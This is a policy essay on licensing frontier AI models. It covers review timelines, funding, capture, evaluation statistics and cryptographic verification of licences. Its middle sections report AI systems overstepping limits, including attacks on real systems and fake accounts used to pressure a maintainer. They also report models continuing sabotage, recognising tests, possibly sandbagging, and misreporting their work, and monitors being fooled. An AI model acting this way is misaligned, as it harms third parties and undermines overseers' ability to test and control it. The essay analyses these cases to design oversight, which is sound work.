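The weakness of this rule became clear in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the evidence and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors in Europe found that it caused severe birth defects, but that outcome had depended on one official's stubbornness. While the application was pending, the company had also given thalidomide to more than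 1,000 doctors for "trials", which the law allowed. *Certified Safe* counts 17 American babies born with defects caused by the drug.

In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug and, more importantly, ended the rule that a company could sell a drug if the agency did not object in time. Since then a company has needed the agency's approval first. In 1980 the median review still took 32.5 months, more than five times the 180 days, although the clock can stop while a company supplies more data. By 2022 the median was 11 months. *Certified Safe* uses these figures to show that agencies get faster with experience. Funding also helped. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, in exchange for agreed targets.

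Drug law still uses release by default at an earlier stage. A company that wants to test a new drug on people tells the FDA and can begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. Trials are supervised and involve few people, and the agency can halt them.

A licensing law could divide the forms of deployment in the same way. If the authority missed its deadline for N-1, Northlake could get a provisional licence to serve a limited number of named customers over the internet, since Northlake can cut off their access later. Northlake should never be allowed to publish the weights just because the authority missed the deadline. Allowing full release by default would reward Northlake for submitting thousands of pages the week before the deadline, while refusing by default would let an overworked or hostile authority block N-1 without giving a reason.

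### A timetable for N-1

Suppose Northlake had not yet trained N-1 and a law like this was in force in 2028. *Certified Safe* sets no fixed deadlines, so the periods here are illustrative. Training takes 87 days on 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Northlake reports that it plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the authority appoints a board |
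| 1 February | Northlake applies for a training authorisation |
| 2 March | The board must decide on the authorisation (30 days) |
| 6 March | Training starts at Harbor Cloud, and work on the list of requirements begins |
| 1 June | Training ends, both sides sign the list and the test plan, and Northlake fixes the final weights file |
| 14 July | Northlake and the verifier finish testing, and the authority confirms that the application is complete |
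| 28 August | The authority must decide (45 days) |
| 27 September | Its only extension ends (30 days), and Northlake can ask a court to order a decision |

The 45 days start only when the application is complete, so Northlake gains nothing by filing part of it early. The authority must say within a few days what is missing, because otherwise it could delay the start indefinitely. If it takes the extension, it has to explain why in writing, and Northlake gets its provisional licence on 28 August unless the board has already found a specific danger. The court could order the authority to decide by a certain date but could not grant the licence itself, because judges are not equipped to evaluate a model.

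Northlake would wait 88 days between the end of training and the decision, though it would have spent much of June and July testing anyway. At 10% a year, the extra 45 days would cost it about $2 million in interest on the $170 million it spent on training. Losing a head start over its competitors could cost far more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6. A company working at that speed would often finish a new model before it had a decision on the last one, so the authority would need a shorter review for models that differ little from one it had already licensed.

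### How much an authority can review

*Certified Safe* expects a small workload because it assumes that each developer releases a new generation every year or two. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but is now well out of date. Epoch AI's forecast implies nearly 60 new notable models above 10²⁶ operations a year between 2027 and 2030, or about one a week. A capability trigger would also require reviews of efficient models below that threshold.

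CAISI, the closest thing the United States has to a testing body for such an authority, had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. According to IFP, a think tank, $10 million of this came from Congress and the rest from a temporary loan. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing, rent or managers. If each review took ten people three months, they could review 17 models a year. Reviewing nearly 60 a year would take about 140 people and cost about $50 million.

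IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a basic version of its present job and $84 million to do all of it. Neither figure covers licensing. Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The FAA employs more than 1,400 people to certify aircraft.

Increasing CAISI's funding has supporters in both parties. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that the centre could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. But by November its allocation was $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head.

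Hiring staff may be harder than securing funding. *Certified Safe* cites a survey finding that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. NIST also requires the centre's staff to be American citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out much of the field.

Developers could pay for the reviews. User fees supply slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products. The ten people who spent three months on N-1 would cost about $900,000, roughly 0.5 per cent of what Northlake spent on training. Northlake can afford that, but an authority funded by fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Congress should therefore set the fees in law and make them due whether a model passes or fails.

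### Large companies and newcomers

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who formerly ran White House AI policy, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. On this view, large developers ask for strict rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. A company's motives do not show whether its proposal is good, and a licensing law would also restrict Anthropic, but there is a real risk that licensing would favour large developers. *Certified Safe* cites research finding that product approval can favour larger, older producers, because companies with many products tend to get quicker decisions and need less evidence.

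*Certified Safe* calls the burden on small firms a shallow problem, which subsidies and extra help from officials could solve. Fees could also rise with a developer's revenue, as they partly do for drugs, where a small company can have the fee for its first application waived. This would reduce the fee for small firms but not the cost of preparing the evidence. Publishing the test methods and example applications would help more, because newcomers could see what had satisfied the authority before. The secrecy of the US review framework makes that harder for them to learn.

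Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a deeper objection to concentration. They argued in 2023 that licensing is neither feasible nor effective, and returned to the subject in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). As training gets cheaper, more people can build a capable model without seeking permission, so licensing restricts only developers who choose to comply. If licensing leaves a few companies supplying everyone, a flaw in one model can cause failures for all its users at once. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping defenders find and fix software flaws.

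A licence probably cannot keep a capability scarce for long, because open models catch up quickly. It can hold back the first and most capable models for some months, but defenders can use that time only if they have access to those models. Sexton proposes giving trusted operators of critical infrastructure access to a new model first, which a provisional licence could allow.

Capture can also happen through people's careers, because most people qualified to judge N-1 have worked for a frontier developer or would like to. Board members and evaluators should give up their shares in AI companies, stay out of cases involving a recent employer, and wait a year or so before joining a company they have judged. A lifetime ban on former industry staff would leave almost nobody to hire. Publishing the rules in advance would also make it harder to pass off a political dismissal as one over a conflict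 of interest. According to Transformer, Burns's removal was attributed partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

### Political favouritism

Sexton asks whether the government would have treated OpenAI as it treated Anthropic in June, since nobody restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities to Fable 5. The administration never fully explained its decision, so the answer is not public. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect.

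Since then the testers have moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. According to ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics fear it could lead officials to alter or suppress findings.

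Sexton argues that the government already has a veto in practice, so a licensing law would at least subject it to rules. That is persuasive, but the law would also give a hostile government a new way to punish developers. In June the Commerce Department had to issue an order and defend it to Congress. If every covered model needed permission, officials could do this just by not acting on a developer's application. Deadlines and a quick route to court are therefore especially important in a licensing system.

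Congress has limited power to protect the authority's head from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of a powerful agency at will. Protection would therefore have to come mostly from procedure. The authority would publish its criteria before anyone applied and give written reasons for each decision, removing only dangerous details and trade secrets. It would also publish the board's vote and any dissent. If the head overruled the board, everyone could see it, and Northlake could use the board's findings in court.

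Appeals protect against unfair refusals much better than against unfair approvals. Northlake will appeal if the authority turns N-1 down, but no company has the same reason to go to court if a well-connected developer gets a licence for a dangerous model. Published dissents would also help guard against unfair approvals, and the law could let the evaluator report directly to Congress when the authority licenses a model against the evaluator's advice.

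## How far test results can support a licence

The board needs three kinds of test results to decide on N-1's licence. Capability tests measure what N-1 could help someone do, such as break into a hospital's network. Safeguard tests measure how well Northlake's filters and refusals stop people from getting that help. Conduct tests measure whether N-1 keeps to its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its safety tests, covers all three.

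The list of requirements that Northlake and the board sign beforehand should include a pass mark for each test. If the board could change a mark after seeing the results, Northlake would press hard for a lower one, and a hostile board could raise it. The marks below are invented.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass mark | If N-1 misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Set N-1 to attack 20 well-defended practice networks | No complete attack | It needs the strongest safeguards |
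| Safeguards | Spend 1,000 skilled hours trying to get forbidden help | No method that works on most forbidden requests | Northlake repairs them and new testers try again |
| Conduct | Give N-1 3,000 long tasks in which breaking the rules would help | No severe breach | The board refuses or limits the licence |

A model that misses the capability mark need not be refused a licence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company's own rules called for stronger safeguards when it decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, and OpenAI went on to release the model. In such cases the decision rests on the safeguards, and many of those are lost once the weights are public. Leaving dangerous data out of training is one safeguard that remains. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, AISI tested this on protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though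 it might not survive fine-tuning. If Northlake applies to publish N-1's weights, the safeguard testers must therefore be free to fine-tune the model.

### From a score to an acceptable risk

Suppose N-1 completes 1,000 independent trials without a severe failure. To call the risk acceptable, the board still has to assume that the trials resemble the work customers will give N-1, that N-1 behaved as it would outside a test, that 1,000 trials are enough to reveal a rare failure, and that officials know how much harm a failure would do. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the board's conclusion may be wrong too.

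Only the limit set by the number of trials can be calculated. If N-1's true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. A clean run therefore lets the board rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 failures. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that N-1 fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million clean trials.

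The trials also have to be independent. If the testers produced 1,000 trials by rewording 50 tasks, the results may be little more informative than 50 trials, which would not rule out a failure rate of about 6%.

Whether 3,000 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Northlake could compensate customers for 3,000 wrongly deleted files, but a single usable design for a pathogen could be catastrophic. The board can't learn from further trials how likely someone with that design is to build and release the pathogen. It needs specialists to estimate that, and their estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred.

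An average failure rate is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. An attacker searches for one wording that gets past the safeguards rather than sending requests at random, then reuses that wording and passes it on. The safeguard test in the table therefore measures hours of skilled effort instead of a failure rate.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Suppose 5 of every 100 models submitted to the authority are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those while wrongly failing 10% of the safe ones. The authority would refuse four of the dangerous models and license the fifth. It would also refuse 9 or 10 of the 95 safe models, so about seven in ten refusals would be mistakes. The test is still useful, since it cuts the share of dangerous models on the market from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 87.

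With a stricter pass mark, the authority would refuse more dangerous models but also more safe ones. A strict mark makes more sense for published weights than for a hosted model, whose licence the authority can suspend.

Repeat attempts can make a strict pass mark ineffective. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, a developer with three attempts has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The authority should count every attempt and allow another only after the developer has changed the model and the evaluator has written new questions.

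All this depends on how often a test catches dangerous models, which nobody knows because evaluators have no large collection of frontier models known to be dangerous on which to try the test. The closest they have is a handful of models that misbehaved in 2026.

### The July incident and the October study

In July 2026 UK AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data on a practice network. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access on to measure the most the models could do, as its *Incident Report* explains. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

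In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had set up some runs wrongly, which led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution, but in other runs it went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed.

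Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run for AISI. They had Mythos 5 summarise its work, as models routinely do on long tasks, up to the point where it was about to submit the code. They then edited the summary and let the model continue, while another AI system simulated responses from the internet. The edits inserted up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

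The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 directly at the same point. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person, but it attacked if they let it continue. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often did the same. If the board tested N-1's conduct by asking questions, it could get perfect answers from a model that would go on to attack.

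For a broader test, the team wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given in runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
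| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but these are weak evidence for either model. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might go further where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. The study also covers only hacking challenges, and a model that breaks the rules there might behave well as a translator or a tutor.

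### Results that depend on effort and set-up

In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems during cyber evaluations that a partner firm had accidentally left connected to the internet. Anthropic then built a simulated challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

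In AISI's test, the two newer models attempted a delivery in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The tests counted different actions, so the figures are not directly comparable. If the pass mark for severe breaches were 5%, Mythos 5.1 would pass AISI's test and fail Anthropic's, both by a wide margin. The list of requirements for N-1 therefore has to specify the test as precisely as the pass mark.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. An evaluator can write thousands of tasks and still leave out the combination of conditions that would reveal serious misconduct.

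Test length also matters. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a one-hour test could have ended before anything went wrong. In AISI's study, Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, and its rate might have been higher than 8% in longer runs. Extra testing can also change a capability rating. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, after several evaluations, the company concluded that Astra was Critical.

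A test's starting point can also change its result. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which four Claude models worked as researchers inside an AI company. None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted. If the scenarios are treated as 297 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. AISI then gave the models jobs in which an earlier AI system had already begun the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A developer whose agents take over one another's unfinished work would need both sets of results.

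### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. All four models in the sabotage study could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. In an earlier AISI round, whose first results appeared in November 2025, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. So even if N-1 never mentions a test, the board can't assume it is unaware of one.

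This makes it hard to interpret the improvement in Anthropic's later models. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of AISI's simulated challenges, although it recognised the purpose 45% of the time when asked. The later models attacked far less, but they also raised the possibility of a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall in attacks came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

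Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it believed that real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings a simulation. That is good advice for a licensing authority, because in July Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated while attacking that person's project. Its reasons were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep one.

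A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, for example because a high score would bring restrictions. Evaluators can compare its scores with its performance in ordinary work, but the comparison may not be conclusive. If N-1 wrote excellent software but did surprisingly badly at hacking, the board should ask for more testing before relaxing any safeguard.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

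Tests stopped one release in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Capability tests alone would therefore have made it look like an improvement, but it did worse than its predecessor on two aspects of conduct. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

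The comparison with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is less reassuring because Astra attempted a delivery in 32% of AISI's runs and was already on sale. If the authority required only that N-1 behave no worse than Northlake's last model, it could keep approving models with the same fault for years. A fixed threshold avoids this, though at first it might also rule out models that people already use.

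Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. The company set the standard, interpreted the results and bore the commercial cost, and a competitor in a greater hurry might decide differently. A licence would apply the same standard to both companies. The case shows that tests of a model's conduct can detect a problem serious enough to change a company's plans, but it doesn't show how many problems they miss, and Anthropic had also tested Mythos 5 before releasing it.

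### What evaluators need to see

An evaluator who can only send questions to N-1 and read its answers could not have made most of these findings. For the capability tests, evaluators need good tools, enough computing power for runs that last days, and a version of N-1 without its filters. For the safeguard tests, they need the version that customers will use. To examine conduct, they need to stop N-1 partway through a task, change the information it has and let it continue, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

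They also need to read N-1's full chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts), not the shortened form that developers often show customers. Järviniemi and colleagues had full access to these notes for every model they analysed, and wrote that they could not have understood the incident without them. But the notes do not prove what a model believes. In July Anthropic said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

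Some questions require access to the developer as well as the model. AISI suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for completing tasks, but it didn't know enough about the training to be confident. METR has wider access for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides can extend it. The licensing law should guarantee evaluators this kind of access, since a developer can end a voluntary agreement when the findings become awkward.

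Greater access also makes testing more dangerous. The July runs were informative partly because they used the real internet, which is also why nobody should repeat them. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for a test and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Evaluators will have to rely more on simulations, which the newest models are increasingly good at recognising.

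### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms depend on conditions that an evaluator cannot create or would not think of. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. It found none as serious as the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs. Each incident required an accidental internet connection, a hacking task and a model that would go too far. Millions of customers will use N-1 in far more combinations of circumstances than testers can create.

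Other harms can occur only with more than one copy of a model. During AISI's July runs, an agent left public messages on the software site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A test that runs one copy of N-1 at a time would miss this. A six-week test also can't show whether people who use N-1 every day for a year come to depend on it too much, or what happens when a customer connects it to a tool that didn't exist during testing.

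Test results can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI and Anthropic both point out that the models in these incidents ran without their usual filters, on tasks that told them to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. If that is right, it would be too harsh to refuse a licence, based on these results alone, to a version of N-1 that only answers questions about tax.

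### Licensing in stages

Test results too weak to justify a full release can still justify a smaller one. With a possible failure rate of 0.3%, N-1 might fail 3,000 times in a million requests, but no more than about 30 times in 10,000. Northlake could investigate each failure it detected and switch the service off if one were serious. The authority could therefore license N-1 first for a few dozen named customers, then for several thousand, and then for the public, deciding at each step whether to go further.

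Each stage also provides evidence for the next. After 100,000 monitored requests of the same kind without a severe failure, the highest plausible failure rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.003%, or 30 failures in a million. Limited licences would also reduce the harm from the test's mistakes. In the example of 100 models, the 9 or 10 safe ones that wrongly failed could still reach some customers while Northlake's competitors gathered better evidence. The dangerous one that passed would start with a few dozen users instead of millions.

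OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out comparable steps for the company's own models. The models begin in sealed environments during research, go through alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them, and get further protection against misuse on release. Under a licensing system, someone outside the company could also refuse the next step.

The calculation works only if Northlake notices the failures. If its monitors catch only half of them, it needs about twice as many clean requests to support the same conclusion. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. The authority should test both N-1 and Northlake's monitors before it relies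 on a clean record.

Early customers may also differ from later ones. A few dozen vetted firms will rarely ask for help with a weapon, so their good record is evidence about N-1's conduct but not about its safeguards against misuse. Before opening N-1 to the public, the authority would need skilled testers to try again to get past those safeguards. Even a long clean record on Northlake's own service would not justify publishing the weights, because that record depends on filters and monitors that anyone who downloads N-1 can leave out.

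## What the certificate says, and how it is signed, changed and withdrawn

To act on the board's decision, Harbor Cloud needs it in a form that a computer can check. The evaluator's certificate and the authority's licence would together provide this, with the licence naming the certificate and setting the conditions. The entries below are invented, for a case in which the board has approved the first and smallest stage of N-1's release.

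| Document | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Developer and model | Northlake, N-1 |
| Certificate | Model hash | SHA-256: 9c41…e07b |
| Certificate | Tested with | System prompt 12, safety filters 3.2, web search and a code runner |
| Certificate | Tests | Capability suite 4.1, safeguard suite 2.0, conduct suite 6.3 |
| Certificate | Results | Complete attacks on 2 of 20 practice networks; no method that got past the filters on most forbidden requests in 1,000 hours; no severe breach in 3,000 tasks |
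| Certificate | Not tested | Several copies working together; tasks longer than 40 hours |
| Certificate | Signature | Fenwick Testing, 14 July 2028 |
| Licence | Number | DL-2028-031, with the hash of the certificate above |
| Licence | Permitted uses | Access over the internet for 40 named customers |
| Licence | Required safeguards | Filters 3.2 or an approved successor, live monitoring, an emergency stop |
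| Licence | Permitted providers | Harbor Cloud, at three listed data centres |
| Licence | Expiry | 28 February 2029 |
| Licence | Signature | Licensing authority, 28 August 2028 |

N-1 missed the pass mark for capability, so the licence requires the strongest safeguards. These safeguards serve the same purpose as the "instructions for continued safety" that *Certified Safe* would attach to each approval. The certificate also lists what Fenwick did not test, because readers might otherwise mistake a missing result for a good one.

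Harbor Cloud can check the hash, the expiry date and its own name on the list. It can't easily tell whether Northlake has let in a 41st customer, so an inspector would have to check that at Northlake. The licence should mark which conditions the provider must enforce. Otherwise Harbor Cloud might read its customers' data to protect itself from blame.

The provider doesn't need the test results either, and some of them could help an attacker. The authority can keep the certificate confidential and put only its hash in the licence. If a court later asks for the certificate, the hash will show whether anyone has altered it.

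### Hashes, signatures and chains of trust

A hash function produces the model hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, and altering one of N-1's 500 billion weights changes about half of the hash's bits. At two gigabytes a second, one machine would hash the one-terabyte file in about eight minutes.

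Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. People did find a way to do this with an older function, MD5, and the makers of the Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used it to make their program look like Microsoft's. The licence should therefore name the hash function it uses, and the authority should be able to switch to another.

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but anyone could type N-1's hash into a fake licence. A digital signature shows who issued the licence. The signer keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes a related number, the public key.

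In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the signer chooses two prime numbers, say 61 and 53, and publishes their product, 3,233, together with an exponent, 17. The signer uses the primes to work out a secret exponent, 2,753. To sign a document whose hash is 2,790, the signer raises 2,790 to the power 2,753, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder, 65, as the signature. To check the signature, Harbor Cloud raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3,233 and gets a remainder of 2,790, which matches the hash. A forger would first have to find the two primes. That is easy for 3,233, but real RSA keys use products of more than 600 digits.

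Harbor Cloud still has to know that the public key belongs to the authority. The usual solution is a chain of trust. The authority keeps a root key on a machine it never connects to a network, and uses it only to sign short statements such as "this is our licensing key for 2028" or "this is Fenwick's key". Harbor Cloud installs the public half of the root key once, after confirming it in person, and can then check everything signed further down the chain. If someone steals the licensing key, the authority uses the root key to cancel it and approve a new one.

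### A public register or a signed file

Harbor Cloud could look up the licence number in a public register, as anyone can with China's website filings. The register is always current, and journalists and rival companies can read it too. But Northlake could quote N-1's number while loading another model, so the register entry must include the hash. The lookup fails when the register is offline, and an intruder who can edit the database can license any model.

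Alternatively, Northlake could hand over the licence as a signed file, which Harbor Cloud's software verifies without contacting anyone. An intruder who breaks into a web server can't forge such a file without the private key. But the signature still verifies after the authority revokes the licence.

The two methods work best together. Northlake supplies the signed licence, and the authority publishes a signed list of every licence's status. An AI authority might have 1,000 current licences. At 10 kilobytes each, they would total 10 megabytes, so every provider could keep a complete copy and update it hourly. A browser can't easily keep a full list of valid website certificates, because there are hundreds of millions of them.

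### When an issuer fails

A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers contain a list of the authorities they accept. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The public found out at the end of August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records, so nobody could be sure of listing all the false certificates. Browser makers stopped accepting every DigiNotar certificate, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

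Google's engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates, known as Certificate Transparency. The operator of a log is supposed to add entries but never remove them. It regularly signs a hash that depends on every entry so far, so anyone who saved an earlier hash can detect a deletion. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without proof of logging.

By then, the logs had already exposed a large issuer, Symantec. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Symantec had created it during an internal test. Symantec first admitted to 23 such certificates, then to well over 100 more after Google found others in the logs. In 2018 Chrome withdrew trust from Symantec's old certificates in stages, which gave website owners time to replace them.

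A public log would be just as useful for AI licences. Harbor Cloud would refuse any licence missing from the log, so a thief or corrupt official would have to log a fraudulent licence before using it there, and Northlake's rivals could notice that no published decision supported it. If someone stole the licensing key, licences logged before the theft could remain valid, and the authority would reissue only the later ones. The authority could also require two officials in different offices to sign each licence with separate keys. A log would help only if someone read it, and it would not expose a bad decision that followed the proper procedure.

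Attacks on signed software show another limit of signatures. The makers of the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian intelligence officers put a back door into a program before its maker signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the properly signed update. A signature shows who approved a file, but the signer may not have known what was in it. Fenwick's signature is therefore useful only if Fenwick hashed the same file it tested.

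### Showing that the tests used this model

The simplest method is for Fenwick's staff to go to Northlake's data centre, watch a machine hash the weights and load them, and run the tests from a sealed drive. Before the visit, Northlake publishes N-1's hash and Fenwick publishes the hash of its question file, so neither side can later change the model or the questions to suit the other. Outsiders still have to trust the people in the room. Fenwick also has to worry that Northlake's machine might record the questions, and Northlake that visitors will be close to its weights.

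In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat verifying evaluation results as a separate task from checking which models and outputs the chips produced. They also warn that proving a model scored below a limit doesn't show that the limit was the right one. The board has to judge whether the limit is right, because cryptography can't settle that.

Protected hardware could replace some of the trust in people. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. Their method would work like this for N-1:

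1. The sealed environment starts from published software, and the chip signs a report of what it has loaded.
2. Northlake and Fenwick check the report. Northlake then sends in the encrypted weights, and Fenwick sends in the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
3. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. It also produces a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

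The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that the team had compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). It produced fewer than two tokens a second, against 202 on the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version running on GPUs with built-in protection might cost as little as five times the normal price.

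N-1 is more than 60 times larger. Its weights would need at least 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs, and in 2025 the team reported that such protection did not extend across several GPUs. The method also depends on the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly broken protected environments. Running the same test on two makers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce, but it would also give a thief two places to steal the weights from. Baker and colleagues set a higher standard, which is that checks should work against a government determined to cheat. They find that chip-based methods still have unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

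### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Northlake would publish a commitment to N-1's weights, a short value that works like a hash. It would run N-1 on a test question, record the arithmetic, and compute a proof that the answer followed from the committed weights. Fenwick could check the proof without having the weights, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker. The check uses random numbers that Northlake can't predict, so even one false step in the arithmetic would almost certainly make it fail.

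The obstacle has been the computing time and memory these proofs need. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented the first general system for turning such proofs into evaluation certificates. For its largest language model, which had 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Since each token needs its own proof, a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would have taken a single machine about 44 years. A later paper, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), measured zkLLM, a system that handles much larger models, at 388 seconds for one inference on a model with 7 billion parameters. The same paper offers a much faster method, in which the developer commits to the whole computation but reveals only a sampled path through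 it. However, this proof exposes some of the weights, and the sample can miss a small deviation.

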